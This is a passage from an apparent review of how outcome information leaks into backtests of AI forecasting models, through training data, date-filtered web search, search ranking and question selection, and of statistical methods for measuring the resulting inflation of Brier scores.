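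They then looked for less obvious leakage by repeating the test with 1,000 calls from autumn 2018 and asking for risks in 2019. "Pandemic" or "disease outbreak" appeared in 2.2% of the answers about 2019 and 8.0% of those about 2020. When they added "supply chain" to the search terms, the shares rose to 19.7% and 26.6%. The name "COVID-19" is stronger evidence of leakage than this last comparison, because no legitimate forecast from 2019 could have contained it, whereas tariff disputes had already given companies good reason to worry about supply chains in 2019.

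Llama 2 learned the word from its training data, which ran until September 2022 for pretraining and July 2023 for fine-tuning, so it knew about the pandemic without seeing past its cutoff. The finding matters because researchers in finance often give models old documents and tell them to ignore what came later. It also gives only a minimum estimate of how often later knowledge affects the answers, because an answer that doesn't mention COVID-19 may still reflect knowledge of the pandemic, for example by rating an airline as unusually risky.

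Removing names and dates from the documents didn't reliably stop GPT-4 from inferring them either. In a separate test, Sarkar and Vafa deleted company names from 100 calls, and GPT-4 still identified 70% of the companies. It identified 61% when they also deleted product names. They removed years and months from another 1,000 calls, and GPT-4's guesses of the year had a correlation of 0.79 with the true years.

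### Winners of close elections

Sarkar and Vafa's second experiment used US House elections from 2014 to 2022. Political scientists often treat very close races as nearly random, since a small change in turnout could reverse the result. If they are right, a forecaster without later information should pick the winner of such races about half the time.

Researchers gave Llama 2 biographies of the top two candidates in each of 732 races, taken from Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia of American politics. They told the model to use only information from before election day and asked which candidate was more likely to win. In races with margins between 0.5% and 2%, the model picked the winner 70% to 80% of the time.

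This strongly suggests that later information reached the forecasts, but it may not all have come from the training data. In their main text, Sarkar and Vafa don't give a date for the biographies. A Ballotpedia page downloaded after an election may describe the winner as a member of Congress, and the prompt would then contain the answer. Their conclusion about the forecasts would still hold, but the result would be weaker evidence of what Llama 2 had memorised. Races this close are also rare, so the accuracy figures are based on a small part of the 732.

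Rerunning the test with biographies archived before each election could separate the two explanations. If accuracy fell to about 50%, the model had been getting the answers from the later biographies. If it stayed near 75%, the model had probably memorised the results.

### A model from 1930 that knew about Roosevelt

The models discussed so far were general-purpose products whose developers had never tried to exclude knowledge of a particular period. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) tried to do this with talkie, the dated model described in *Introducing talkie*. It has 13 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). They trained it on 260 billion tokens of English text that was supposed to date from before 1931, including books, newspapers, patents and court decisions.

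They published the model's answer to a question about who was president in 1936 and what important laws he signed. It named Franklin D. Roosevelt and listed the National Recovery Act, the Agricultural Adjustment Act and the Emergency Banking Act. They attribute this answer to an earlier 7-billion-parameter version in the text, but to the 13-billion-parameter model in the caption. They also report that the larger model could give some correct details about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

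A model with no later information might have guessed Roosevelt's name, because he was governor of New York in 1930 and had run for vice president in 1920. It could hardly have guessed the names of three laws from his presidency. The answer dates two of them to 1935, though Congress passed both in 1933, an error one might expect from a model that had seen only scattered references to them. An account of Germany's division after a second world war could not appear in a text from the 1920s, although the words "united nations" could.

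Levine and colleagues attribute the Roosevelt answer to imperfect filtering of the training text. They describe two ways for later text to get past a date filter:

- A library record may give the wrong date for a scanned document. If a catalogue lists a 1937 volume under 1907, a program that selects documents by date will accept all of it.
- An old work may contain newer additions. A 1950 edition of a Victorian novel might carry the novel's original date in the catalogue but open with an introduction that mentions the war.

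They had trained a classifier to find documents with anachronistic phrases, but it evidently missed some. A newer introduction of a few pages can be hard to detect in a long book that is otherwise old.

Other developers of dated models report similar problems. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) warns that misdated scans of printed text can add later information to a corpus. *A Language Model from 1913* reports that some leakage remained after extensive filtering of the training text and fine-tuning data. It adds that a model might also absorb social values from after 1913, which would be much harder to notice than the name of a later president.

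Transcription and fine-tuning could also add later facts. Levine and colleagues found that modern AI systems sometimes insert modern facts when transcribing scanned pages. For fine-tuning, they used Anthropic's Claude models to rate talkie's answers and hold practice conversations with it. They acknowledge that this gave the model some modern habits, such as the smaller version's tendency to answer in lists. They don't report testing how much of its knowledge of later facts came from fine-tuning, which they could do by asking the version from before fine-tuning the same questions.

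The amount of leaked text was probably small. Levine and colleagues measured how well talkie predicted the wording of nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from *The New York Times*. Its predictions got worse for events after 1930, as expected if its training data contained little about later history. The decline was especially clear for the 1950s and 1960s. Leaked text about the 1930s and 1940s might have made those decades easier to predict, but so might their closer resemblance to the world of 1930.

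*Introducing talkie* also describes models of this kind as "contamination-free by construction", which is too strong, because the model knows about the New Deal. Its developers had Python programming tests in mind, and its training data may well contain none of those, but a backtest on the politics of the 1930s would be contaminated.

### Ranking the evidence

The table ranks the cases by how strongly they show that a model used information from after the cutoff date its testers had set. That cutoff was either an as-of date or the supposed end of the training data.

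| Rank | Case | Could a good guess explain it? | After the stated or intended cutoff? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "COVID-19" in forecasts from 2019 | No | No |
| 2 | talkie on the New Deal and postwar Germany | No | Yes |
| 3 | Winners of close House races | Very unlikely | No |
| 4 | GPT-4 on the 2022 Oscars | Partly | Yes |
| 5 | GPT-4o on a November 2023 earthquake | Depends on the unpublished answers | Yes |
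| 6 | GPT-4o on the Biden–Xi meeting | Yes | Yes |
| 7 | GPT-4o on Speaker Johnson | Unlikely | No, within the cutoff month |

I rank the COVID-19 result first because Sarkar and Vafa published the prompt, ran it on 1,000 documents and counted occurrences of a word that did not exist in 2019. The evidence for talkie is nearly as good, and its developers accept that later text got into the training data, but they published only one full answer. I put the Oscars above the earthquake because hundreds of trials were recorded and OpenAI has admitted that some newer data was present. A detailed published answer about the earthquake would change the order.

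The Speaker Johnson case comes last because a cutoff of "October 2023" doesn't exclude 25 October, even though GPT-4o clearly had information about the result. The only firm example of a model with information from after its cutoff is talkie, and that cutoff was a target set by its developers. Apart from OpenAI's own footnote, the evidence against the cutoffs of GPT-4 and GPT-4o is only suggestive. None of these models had information about an event from after its release.

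## How do search tools and question selection give outcomes away?

A model with clean training data can still get the answer through search during the test. *ForecastGym* (Tao, Li and Fan, 2026) demonstrated this with Gemini 3.8 Flash, which Google released on 2 September 2026. Its 60 prediction-market questions were still open on 14 September, so the model could not have memorised the outcomes. When the model forecast from search results saved while the questions were open, its average Brier score was 0.224. Repeating the searches after the questions had resolved improved the score to 0.137, even though the search service's date filter was set to exclude later pages.

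Most forecasting systems search the web, because recent news usually helps. In a backtest, the search should return only what a person could have found on the as-of date, but ordinary search engines can't do this reliably. The choice of questions can also give outcomes away, even to a model without a search tool.

### New information under old dates

A date filter checks the date attached to a page, which may be much older than the information on it. During the dispute over the forecasting bot FiveThirtyNine, a critic tested Google's date filter. Their first search was for "Israel attack on Iran", limited to pages from before October 2023. Google dated the top result 11 August 2022, but the article contained updates from 19 April 2024, which could have given away the answer to the bot's test question about such an attack.

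*Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* measured how common such pages are. The researchers took 393 resolved questions from Metaculus and used the day each question opened as its as-of date. A language model wrote 10 to 20 search queries per question, and the researchers collected about 100 pages for each through Google's date filter. They repeated this with DuckDuckGo, which gave usable results for 389 questions. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b then compared each page with the correct answer and rated any information from after the as-of date from 0 (none, or irrelevant) to 4 (reveals the answer).

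| | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|
| Pages collected | 38,879 | 34,454 |
| Pages with any information from after the as-of date | 33.2% | 34.5% |
| Questions with at least one page rated 3 or 4 (a major clue or the answer) | 71.0% | 81.2% |
| Questions with at least one page rated 4 (the answer) | 41.0% | 54.8% |

Some of these pages had changed since they were first published. For a 2021 question about whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental missile before 2024, Google returned a launch database that was first published in 2017 and updated through 2023. Another result was a 2016 article whose text had no later information, but a box of related articles beside it mentioned a launch in December 2023.

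Checking a page's date doesn't always show whether it contains later information. One page was marked as last updated in 2020 but included the fact that Finland had joined NATO in 2023. A page can also reveal an outcome by leaving something out. For a question about whether the United States and Iran would be at war by 2024, Google returned a CNN timeline of the conflict that ran to 2025 and listed no war.

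The shares of affected questions are probably somewhat too high. Two people checked the model's ratings on 134 pages. Of the 23 pages that the model had rated 4, they agreed on 18 and gave the other five a 3. That is good accuracy for a single page, but each question has about 100 pages and counts as affected if the model flags one of them, so even rare errors can affect many questions. If the model wrongly gave a 4 to one page in 500, about 18% of clean questions would count as affected, and a check of 134 pages is too small to rule out that error rate.

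To measure the effect on forecasts, the researchers used 93 yes-or-no questions from 2025, all of which opened after gpt-oss-120b's reported cutoff. They gave the model different sets of the pages that Google had returned:

| Pages given to the model | Average Brier score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.244 |
| Only pages with no later information | 0.242 |
| Only pages rated 3 or 4 | 0.108 |
| Only pages rated 4 | 0.129 |

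Leaking pages improved the score from 0.24 to about 0.11, while clean pages hardly improved it. These results don't measure the average effect of date-filtered search, because the researchers chose these 93 questions for having at least one page that revealed the answer. They also gave the model only the leaking pages, which a real search would have mixed with dozens of clean ones.

*AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on a forecasting system, found much less leakage. It estimates that about 1.65% of the system's search results contained later information. When the developers removed the suspect forecasts, the system's scores barely changed. The two findings differ less than these percentages suggest, because the 33% in the larger study includes pages whose later information had little to do with the question. On the 93 questions, only 2.6 pages in about 100 revealed the answer.

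A single leaking page can be enough to give an outcome away. *LEAF* (2026), a forecasting benchmark, describes a question about which leader would be the first to leave office by the end of 2025, with an as-of date in June. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro gave one outcome a probability of 92% after its search returned an article from September. Without that article, it gave 0%. The effect of leakage on an average score therefore depends more on how many questions have a leaking page that the model reads than on the share of pages that leak.

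### Ranking by hindsight

Search results can leak information about later events even if nobody has edited the pages. According to *Evaluating LLMs in Finance Requires Explicit Bias Consideration* (2026), modern search engines rank pages by signals such as clicks, links and importance judged in retrospect. A search today for pages from 2022 uses today's signals, which include clicks and links made since then.

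Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" and restricted the results to pages from before 2020. The first result was misdated and contained later information. The second was about the Electoral College, which formally elects the US president. They argue that this article was relevant to the search only because of the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. This is slightly overstated, because Congress already counted electoral votes on 6 January, but few people would have searched for the date for that reason.

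Their other examples follow the same pattern. A search for "wuhan" limited to before December 2018 prominently returned results about the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which became internationally famous only during the pandemic. A search for "October 7" limited to before 2022 returned articles about conflict in the Middle East, although Hamas attacked Israel in 2023. A comparison search for "June 18" with the same limit returned ordinary results about the date, with no mention of the Battle of Waterloo.

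Later events affect which predictions people remember, which can skew the search results that a forecasting model reads. Suppose that in 2023 twenty columnists predicted an Israeli attack on Iran and twenty predicted that there would be none. After the attack, readers would link more often to the columnists who had been right. A model reading the top ten results could then see mostly correct predictions. A filter for later facts would not remove these articles, because they were all written in 2023.

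Paleka and colleagues chose their examples by hand, and they strongly suspect but have not proven that search rankings reflect hindsight. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) now provides some systematic evidence. It tested a search service that returns only pages saved by a given date, using matched pairs of research papers and software packages. The service slightly favoured the ones that became prominent after that date, about as much as live search did. Ranking is therefore a real source of leakage, but its size is unknown because Cole and colleagues don't report how much it would improve a forecast.

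### What filters, snapshots and keyword search can fix

Date filters remove some leaks, but how many depends on the search service. Tao and colleagues counted the questions for which a search after the outcome returned something that all but stated the answer:

| Search service | No date filter | With date filter |
|---|---|---|
| Serper (Google's results) | 73% | 43% |
| Tavily | 87% | 60% |
| Exa | 90% | 92% |

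The same check flagged 10% of questions when they applied it to results saved before the outcome, mostly because the answer was already public or the checking model had made a mistake. So a small part of each figure isn't leakage. Exa's filter removed every result with a later date but let through results with no date, which made up 61% of the total. Gemini's Brier score with those results was 0.080. Excluding all undated pages could discard most of the evidence, because only 37% of the documents that Tao and colleagues collected had a date.

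Date-filtered search can leak more information about outcomes than no search at all, because a search tool looks for text about the exact event in question. In a stock-ranking test in *TEMPO* (2026), one model's leakage rate was 5.4% when researchers only told it to ignore later information, and 9.8% when it used date-filtered search.

Many testers use more than a date filter to keep later information from the model being tested. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes four layers: a date filter, a language model that looks for later information in the text of each result, date limits on the system's other tools, and a block on the websites used to settle the questions. The language model catches many pages with misleading dates but misses some. *LEAF* also uses language models to check dates, but human experts still found later information in 8 of 500 event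 descriptions (1.6%).

Removing a page can bias the test. Paleka and colleagues point out that an updated article may originally have pointed to the wrong outcome. A forecaster working on the as-of date would have read that version and might have been misled. If the filter discards the whole article, the model avoids the mistake and appears more skilful than it is.

A filter that has access to the correct answer can also reveal it, because the pages a model sees can then depend on the outcome. For example, if a filter removed many articles about the candidate who won an election and few about the loser, the difference in coverage would be a clue to who won. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) makes this criticism of Agentic Time Machine, a system that filters live web pages using such a filter.

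Snapshots, saved copies of pages from a known date, solve the problem of later edits and sidebars. Cole and colleagues had a model forecast 150 resolved questions from the prediction market Polymarket. With snapshots, its Brier score matched the market's. With only a filter on publication dates, it beat the market by 0.052, which is much more likely to reflect leakage than skill. The snapshots may still have let a little leakage through, since all the models that Tao and colleagues tested on saved results did worse than the market, by about 0.02 to 0.05.

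In a separate check, Cole and colleagues found later or undatable content in 3 of 300 search sessions for research papers and 1 of 300 for software. These rates are low, but using snapshots doesn't correct the ranking if a present-day search engine chooses among them. Saving the search results on the as-of date, as Tao and colleagues did, also preserves the ranking, but it works only for searches that somebody ran at the time.

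Paleka and colleagues suggest plain keyword search as a remedy for hindsight in the ranking. One such method, TF-IDF, ranks a page by how often it contains the search words and gives more weight to rare words. It doesn't use clicks, links or associations learned from later events, such as the one between 6 January and the Capitol. But it can't detect edits to a page, so it needs to search saved snapshots. The word counts should also come only from pages saved by the as-of date, or later news could affect which words are treated as rare.

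Keyword search also tends to find less useful pages. Tao and colleagues tested a similar method, BM25, on their saved search results. Gemini's Brier score (lower is better) on its last forecast for each question was 0.249 with BM25 and 0.227 when it read all the results. That difference was not statistically significant, but BM25 did significantly worse than their standard set-up, in which Gemini read the newest results and kept notes (0.218). A tester who switches to keyword search may therefore underestimate how well a model can forecast with a modern search engine.

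### When a resolved question reveals its answer

A backtest uses only questions that have resolved, because the tester needs to know the outcomes. This selection can give away the answer without any leaked text, a problem Paleka and colleagues call logical leakage.

Their example is a question asked in 2021: will Queen Elizabeth II live to be 100? She would have turned 100 on 21 April 2026. The answer could become "no" on any day before then, but it could not become "yes" until that birthday. Suppose a tester includes the question in a backtest in 2025. A model that knows the year of the test can reason that the question must have resolved, and that only "no" was possible by 2025. In symbols:

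P(yes | resolved by 2025) = P(yes and resolved by 2025) / P(resolved by 2025) = 0

A careful forecaster in 2021 might have given the Queen a 40% chance of reaching 100, which would have scored 0.16. The model that reasons from the date of the test answers 0% and gets a perfect score of 0, without needing any information about her health or death.

For questions about whether something will happen before a deadline, the bias usually runs towards "yes". Imagine 100 questions about events that might happen within ten years. Half of the events will happen, at a steady rate of five a year. A tester who collects the resolved questions after two years will have ten, all with the answer "yes". A forecaster who always says 90% would score 0.01 on those ten questions, but 0.41 on the full hundred, which is worse than the 0.25 for always saying 50%. *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled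 events* (2025) reports this effect in real data from Metaculus.

Paleka and colleagues found questions whose early resolution gave away the answer in two published datasets. Danny Halawi's earlier paper on AI forecasting used questions that resolved between June 2023 and January 2024. Some of them had much later deadlines, including one about whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036. Early resolution gave away the answer to at least 3.8% of the questions in that dataset, and to at least 10% in the dataset for PROPHET, another forecasting benchmark.

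These shares are small but could still affect comparisons between models. If a forecaster would otherwise have answered 50% on the affected questions, working out the answers would improve its average Brier score by about 0.01 on the first dataset and 0.025 on the second. The best and worst of the four models that Tao and colleagues ranked were only 0.027 apart. Paleka and colleagues acknowledge they have no proof that such flaws inflated any published result. To exploit them, a model would have to detect that it was in a backtest or learn the pattern from similar questions.

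They recommend using a question only if the tester could confirm every possible answer at the time of the test. The question about the Queen failed this rule in 2025 but has passed it since what would have been her 100th birthday, when either answer could have been confirmed. In practice, this means selecting questions by whether their deadlines have passed, not by whether they have resolved. The main drawback is that fewer questions are available, especially about the distant future. The Sudan question, for instance, can't be used until 2036.

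### Questions written from the news

Researchers who need more questions sometimes have a language model write them from news articles. For example, the model can turn an article from November 2024 into a question that somebody might have asked in October. But journalists mostly report things that happened. They write about schools closing in one state but seldom about schools staying open in another.

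Daily Oracle, a benchmark built from daily news, includes a question about whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. An honest forecaster would have put the probability close to zero. But nobody would have thought to ask unless it had happened, so a model that recognises this style of question can safely answer "yes". Paleka and colleagues estimate that over 90% of the dataset's questions are this specific, though they call that a subjective judgement.

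To test whether such questions contain shortcuts, they trained a small language model from 2021 on the earlier questions and tested it on later ones. It had no search tool and could not have read about the events. It was right on over 80% of Daily Oracle's yes-or-no questions, where guessing would give 50%. It also reached up to 80% on questions with four options, where guessing would give 25%. On ordinary questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold, its accuracy was only 55% and 59%. A weak model with no news is very unlikely to forecast as well as it did on the first two sets, so the wording of the questions and options must have given away many of the answers.

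Better question writing reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. When Paleka and colleagues generated new four-option questions with a newer model and improved instructions, the small model still got 55% right. Some researchers also alter each question to create versions whose answer is "no", but the questions often remain oddly specific.

*Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) uses monthly snapshots of news pages from Common Crawl, so the articles have reliable dates. Its questions require a short answer, such as a name, instead of "yes" or "no", which prevents a model from scoring well by always answering "yes". These questions can still reveal that something happened. For example, a model asked "Who will become the company's new chief executive in May?" learns that the company will appoint one.

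News coverage also affects which questions a backtest leaves out. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a company that closes early in 2025. In 2024, a forecaster could reasonably have been asked about its revenue for the third quarter of 2025, and the correct answer would have been zero. But journalists write little about a company after it closes, so a model writing questions from late-2025 news is unlikely to include that one. The backtest will then contain too many companies that survived.

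Requiring every answer to be checkable doesn't solve these problems. By mid-November 2024, a tester could have confirmed either answer to the Detroit question, but its wording would still have suggested "yes". A better approach is to write the questions from articles published before the as-of date and look up the answers afterwards, so the outcome can't influence which questions get asked.

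## How much does leakage raise a forecasting score, and can the amount be measured?

A tester can measure the effect of leaking search results by running the same model with and without the leaking pages. The effect of memorised outcomes is harder to measure, because nobody can cleanly remove them from a trained model. Most researchers have relied on the before-and-after check from the first section, which can't separate the effect of leakage from that of recency. Zhang and Stadie show how to measure leakage if the tester has something more to work with, such as the exact cutoff or a similar model that wasn't trained on the outcomes.

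### The before-and-after check

A model can only have memorised outcomes from before its cutoff, so testers usually suspect leakage if it forecasts better on questions that resolved before the cutoff than on later ones. For example, *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) treats a much better Brier score on pre-cutoff questions as evidence that models told to answer as of 1 January 2023 were still using what they knew.

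As the first section described, Zhang and Stadie got false alarms from this check for four of five leading models, using only questions that resolved after the models' documented cutoffs. They drew these from a set of 1,646 yes-or-no questions from ForecastBench, a public benchmark that collects questions from prediction markets and forecasting sites. They scored each forecast by its improvement over the crowd:

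Score = (*c* − *y*)² − (*p* − *y*)²

Here *c* is the crowd forecast, *p* is the model's forecast and *y* is the outcome, so a positive score means the model beat the crowd.

The models were OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the Chinese models Kimi K2.6 and MiniMax-M3. The first four had false gaps of 0.044 to 0.061 between earlier and later questions. MiniMax-M3's gap was only 0.017, but it had the latest cutoff and so the shortest test period, from March to July 2026. When measured over that period, the other models' gaps were 0.015 or less, with GPT-5.5's falling from 0.061 to 0.008. Recency would explain this, because a model's knowledge goes further out of date over a longer period.

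Zhang and Stadie also take the shrinking gaps as evidence that the documented cutoffs were correct, but this is less convincing. If a model had trained on a few months of text from after its stated cutoff, starting the test in March 2026 would probably have removed the leaked questions too and shrunk the gap in the same way. This could well have happened with GPT-5.5, because some of its training data date from as late as February 2026. The false alarms are therefore good evidence against the check but not proof.

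The check can also miss contamination. *Test of Time* (Zhang, Dev and colleagues, 2025) used an AI to write 1,643 multi-step questions from mathematics and physics papers. Eight models did slightly better on questions from papers published after their cutoffs, by 2.2 percentage points on average. On fill-in-the-blank questions made from the papers' abstracts, accuracy mostly fell after the cutoff, by 3.5 to 5.3 points for three models on one set of papers and by 0.7 to 2.3 points for three models on another. The models had probably seen many of the earlier papers in both cases, so the result depended on the type of question.

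A change in the mix of questions can also hide leakage. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) tested six models without search on 3,000 questions from the prediction market Polymarket, comparing those that resolved by the end of 2024 with those that resolved after June 2025. Leakage usually makes scores better on earlier questions, but four Claude models had better Brier scores on the later ones, by 0.010 to 0.031. Two older Qwen models also improved, by 0.021 and 0.030, even though their October 2023 cutoff came before nearly all the questions in both groups. The later questions were therefore probably easier, which could have hidden leakage in the earlier ones. The later period also starts before three of the four Claude cutoffs the paper lists, so some of its outcomes may have leaked too.

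### Why scores alone can't separate recency from leakage

Recency and leakage can both improve a model's scores on the earlier questions, and Zhang and Stadie prove that no analysis of forecasts and outcomes alone can separate the two. The proof starts from a simple equation for the average Brier score on any group of questions:

Measured score = honest score − leakage

Leakage is the amount by which memorised outcomes lower a model's score, where lower is better, compared with what it would have scored using only legitimate information. The model has no memorised outcomes for events after its training cutoff, so its score on those events is free of leakage. For events before the cutoff, the tester sees only the lowered score and can't tell from that score alone how much of it is due to leakage.

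Suppose a model averages 0.20 on questions after its cutoff and 0.15 on questions before it. There are many possible explanations:

| Explanation | Honest score before the cutoff | Leakage |
|---|---|---|
| The model had fresher knowledge of the earlier period | 0.15 | 0 |
| The model memorised some outcomes | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| The earlier questions were harder, and the model memorised more outcomes | 0.24 | 0.09 |

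All three fit the same forecasts and outcomes, so we can't calculate from those data which is correct. More questions would make the estimate of 0.15 more precise but would not show how to divide it. The only firm limit is that an average Brier score can't exceed 1, so the leakage could be anything from 0 to 0.85.

A tester could narrow this range by assuming that a model without leakage does no worse than always answering 50%, which scores 0.25. Leakage could then have improved the score by at most 0.10. But weak models can do worse than 0.25. The smaller Qwen model in Li and colleagues' test scored 0.264 on the earlier questions.

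Equal scores before and after the cutoff also don't show that a backtest is free of leakage. A model that averages 0.20 on both sides may have no leakage, or memory may have improved its score on the earlier questions from 0.24 to 0.20.

Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu proved in 2025 that testers can't recover a model's true forecasting ability once it has trained on the outcomes. Zhang and Stadie add recency as a separate factor and work out what extra information would be enough to measure the leakage.

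### A formula for the inflation

How much does memory improve the score on a single question? Let *h* be the honest forecast, the one the model would have made from legitimate information. Zhang and Stadie assume that memory moves the forecast some fraction *w* of the way from *h* to the outcome *y*:

*p* = (1 − *w*)*h* + *wy*

If *w* is 0, memory has no effect. If *w* is 1, the model simply gives the outcome. Subtracting *y* from both sides gives the error that remains:

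*p* − *y* = (1 − *w*)(*h* − *y*)

If the honest Brier score is *b* = (*h* − *y*)², the measured score is therefore (1 − *w*)²*b*, and the inflation is the difference between them:

Inflation = *b* − (1 − *w*)²*b* = *b* · *w*(2 − *w*)

In the first section's Nobel example, an honest forecaster gave the eventual winner a probability of 0.30, for a Brier score of 0.49. The table shows what different amounts of memory would do to that score:

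| *w* | Forecast | Brier score | Inflation | Share of the benefit of full memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.49 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.1 | 0.37 | 0.397 | 0.093 | 19% |
| 0.3 | 0.51 | 0.240 | 0.250 | 51% |
| 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.1225 | 0.3675 | 75% |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.49 | 100% |

Moving a forecast halfway toward the remembered outcome gives 75% of the benefit of full memory, and even moving it a tenth of the way gives 19%.

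The inflation also depends on *b*. If the forecast without leakage had been 0.90, its Brier score would have been 0.01, and perfect recall of the outcome could have improved the score by at most 0.01. Leakage has the largest effect when the outcome was surprising and the training data covered it well enough for the model to learn it.

Knowing what share of questions leaked isn't enough to work out how much the average score changed, because the change also depends on what the model would have forecast without the leak. Suppose a model fully memorised 10 outcomes in a test of 100 questions, and all 10 events happened. Its average Brier score improves by 0.049 if it would otherwise have given each event a probability of 0.30, but by only 0.001 if it would have given each 0.90.

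The formula assumes that memory never misleads a model, which isn't always true. In *Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts*, Bhaskara, Gupta and Yeon (2026) asked four leading models, including GPT-5.5, about 1,300 prediction-market questions that had resolved in 2023 and 2024. They told the models to use any genuine memory of the event. The models sometimes remembered the wrong outcome, and their Brier scores on those questions were much worse. In the Nobel example, a model that wrongly remembered a loss and moved its forecast halfway towards that outcome would answer 0.15. Its Brier score would rise from 0.49 to 0.7225, a *w* of about −0.21.

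These models were told to use their memories, so the study doesn't show how often false memories affect an ordinary backtest. But false memories could partly cancel the benefit of true ones. Zhang and Stadie's methods for measuring leakage don't rely on the formula, and they estimate the net effect of true and false memories.

### An experiment with planted leakage

Once a commercial model has seen an outcome, nobody can observe what it would have forecast without that knowledge. Zhang and Stadie therefore added outcomes to a model's training text themselves. They further trained two copies of an open model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B-Base, on about 95 million tokens of text. Most of the text came from Wikipedia and was the same for both copies. They mixed in documents about forecasting questions, which another AI had written in the style of news articles, encyclopedia entries and analysts' notes.

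One copy of the model received documents that stated the outcomes. The control copy received the same documents with the outcomes removed, so it gained similar background knowledge but no answers. As a check, a separate AI had to be able to answer each question from the version with the outcome but not from the version without it.

The experiment used 988 questions that had resolved before a pretend cutoff in April 2026. Zhang and Stadie left out questions that the original model answered correctly and confidently. They randomly assigned each remaining question 0, 1, 4, 16 or 64 documents.

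With no documents about a question, the two copies scored about the same (a difference of −0.003). One document stating the outcome improved the Brier score by about 0.01, 16 documents by about 0.04, and 64 by 0.063. Recency also improved scores. On the topics covered by the documents, the control copy scored 0.036 better than the original model, even though it had read none of the outcomes.

Leakage helped most on the questions where the control copy's error was largest. Across five groups of questions sorted by that error, the inflation with 64 documents rose from 0.010 in the easiest group to 0.128 in the hardest. The formula's predictions were fairly accurate except in the hardest group, where they were too high. The value of *w* was about 0.5 in the three easiest groups but only 0.16 in the hardest, so the outcomes seem to have had less influence on the copy that had read them when they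 contradicted the forecast it would otherwise have made.

A question is "hard" here if the control copy's forecast turned out to be badly wrong, which nobody could know in advance. Sorting questions this way may also exaggerate the pattern, because it selects the cases where the control copy did especially badly. When Zhang and Stadie instead sorted questions by how uncertain the crowd had been beforehand, the inflation with 64 documents was 0.068 in each of the two less uncertain thirds and 0.053 in the most uncertain third. Leakage therefore helps most when an outcome is surprising, but a tester can't find the affected questions just by picking those that looked uncertain.

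The experiment used one model and a brief period of extra training, so the exact amounts may not apply to commercial models. The rise with repetition probably does apply, because it also appeared in the Hubble project's models, which researchers trained from scratch on data containing planted test questions.

### Measuring leakage with a known cutoff or a clean model

A tester who knows the model's training cutoff can estimate leakage by looking for a sudden drop in score between questions that resolved just before that date and questions that resolved just after it, a method called regression discontinuity. The model's background knowledge should go out of date gradually, but its memory of outcomes stops at the cutoff. The size of the drop is therefore an estimate of the leakage on questions near that date.

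This works only if the cutoff is correct and nothing else, such as the type of question, changes suddenly at the same time. The jump can also be small even when a model has a lot of leakage on older questions. The developer may have collected little text about events from the few weeks before the cutoff, so the model has memorised fewer of those outcomes. And some questions that resolve just after the cutoff are practically settled before it, for example when one candidate has a decisive lead in the polls.

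The planted-leakage experiment shows that the jump can also be larger than the actual inflation. For the copy that had read the outcomes, the jump at the pretend cutoff was 0.052, about twice its average inflation of 0.024 on the planted questions. Because 83% of the planted outcomes were "no", this copy had become more likely to answer "no" to every question. This barely hurt its forecasts on questions before the cutoff, which mostly resolved "no", but it made its forecasts on later questions worse. Zhang and Stadie attribute 0.025 of the jump to memorised outcomes, 0.015 to the shift towards "no" and 0.012 to a jump that also appeared in the control copy. None of the three parts was statistically significant. A jump in a commercial model may likewise combine better scores before the cutoff with worse scores after it.

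A tester who wants to correct the whole backtest can compare the model with another that hasn't seen any of the outcomes, a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose the tested model's average Brier score is 0.15 before its cutoff and 0.20 after it, and the clean model's scores for the same two periods are 0.21 and 0.23. The clean model's score got worse by 0.02, which must be due to recency or harder questions. The tested model's got worse by 0.05. The remaining 0.03 is the estimated leakage:

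Leakage = (0.20 − 0.15) − (0.23 − 0.21) = 0.03

Leakage-adjusted score = 0.15 + 0.03 = 0.18

The clean model can be worse overall, because only the change in its score matters. But the method assumes that without leakage both models' scores would have changed by the same amount. This assumption is hard to meet because a model that hasn't seen the outcomes usually has an earlier cutoff. Its knowledge is already out of date when the test period begins, so its score may fall less as that knowledge ages further. The calculation would then count some of the tested model's benefit from more recent knowledge as leakage.

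Zhang and Stadie show this error with GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose cutoff is in 2021. When they used it for comparison instead of the better-matched GPT-5, the leakage estimate for one model rose from 0.020 to 0.055. A mismatch in the other direction would hide leakage. Testers can look for a mismatch by comparing the two models' trends on later questions that neither could have memorised, but they can't check the earlier period directly.

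Zhang and Stadie also tested a method that needs neither a cutoff nor a second model. They gave a model each question in several wordings and checked whether its average forecast was related to the remaining error. The relationship should be positive if leakage has moved the forecasts only part of the way to the known outcomes. The method detected the planted leakage after adjustments for overconfidence, but it can't measure the amount of leakage, and it misses outcomes that a model has memorised completely. On real questions, the result changed with the type of adjustment, so they don't rely on it.

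### Results for commercial and open models

For four leading models, Zhang and Stadie looked for a jump in scores at the cutoff, using the 90 days on either side. They then subtracted any jump in the scores of two comparison models, MiniMax-M3 and Claude Opus 4.7. The test still works if a comparison model has seen some of the outcomes, as long as its memory doesn't change suddenly at that cutoff. The last column shows the smallest real jump that the test would have an 80% chance of detecting.

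| Model | Documented cutoff | Jump at the cutoff (95% confidence interval) | Detectable jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | March 2025 | −0.009 (−0.055 to 0.055) | 0.077 |
| Kimi K2.6 | April 2025 | 0.022 (−0.092 to 0.066) | 0.111 |
| GPT-5.4 | August 2025 | −0.051 (−0.130 to 0.007) | 0.098 |
| GPT-5.5 | December 2025 | 0.034 (−0.007 to 0.070) | 0.053 |

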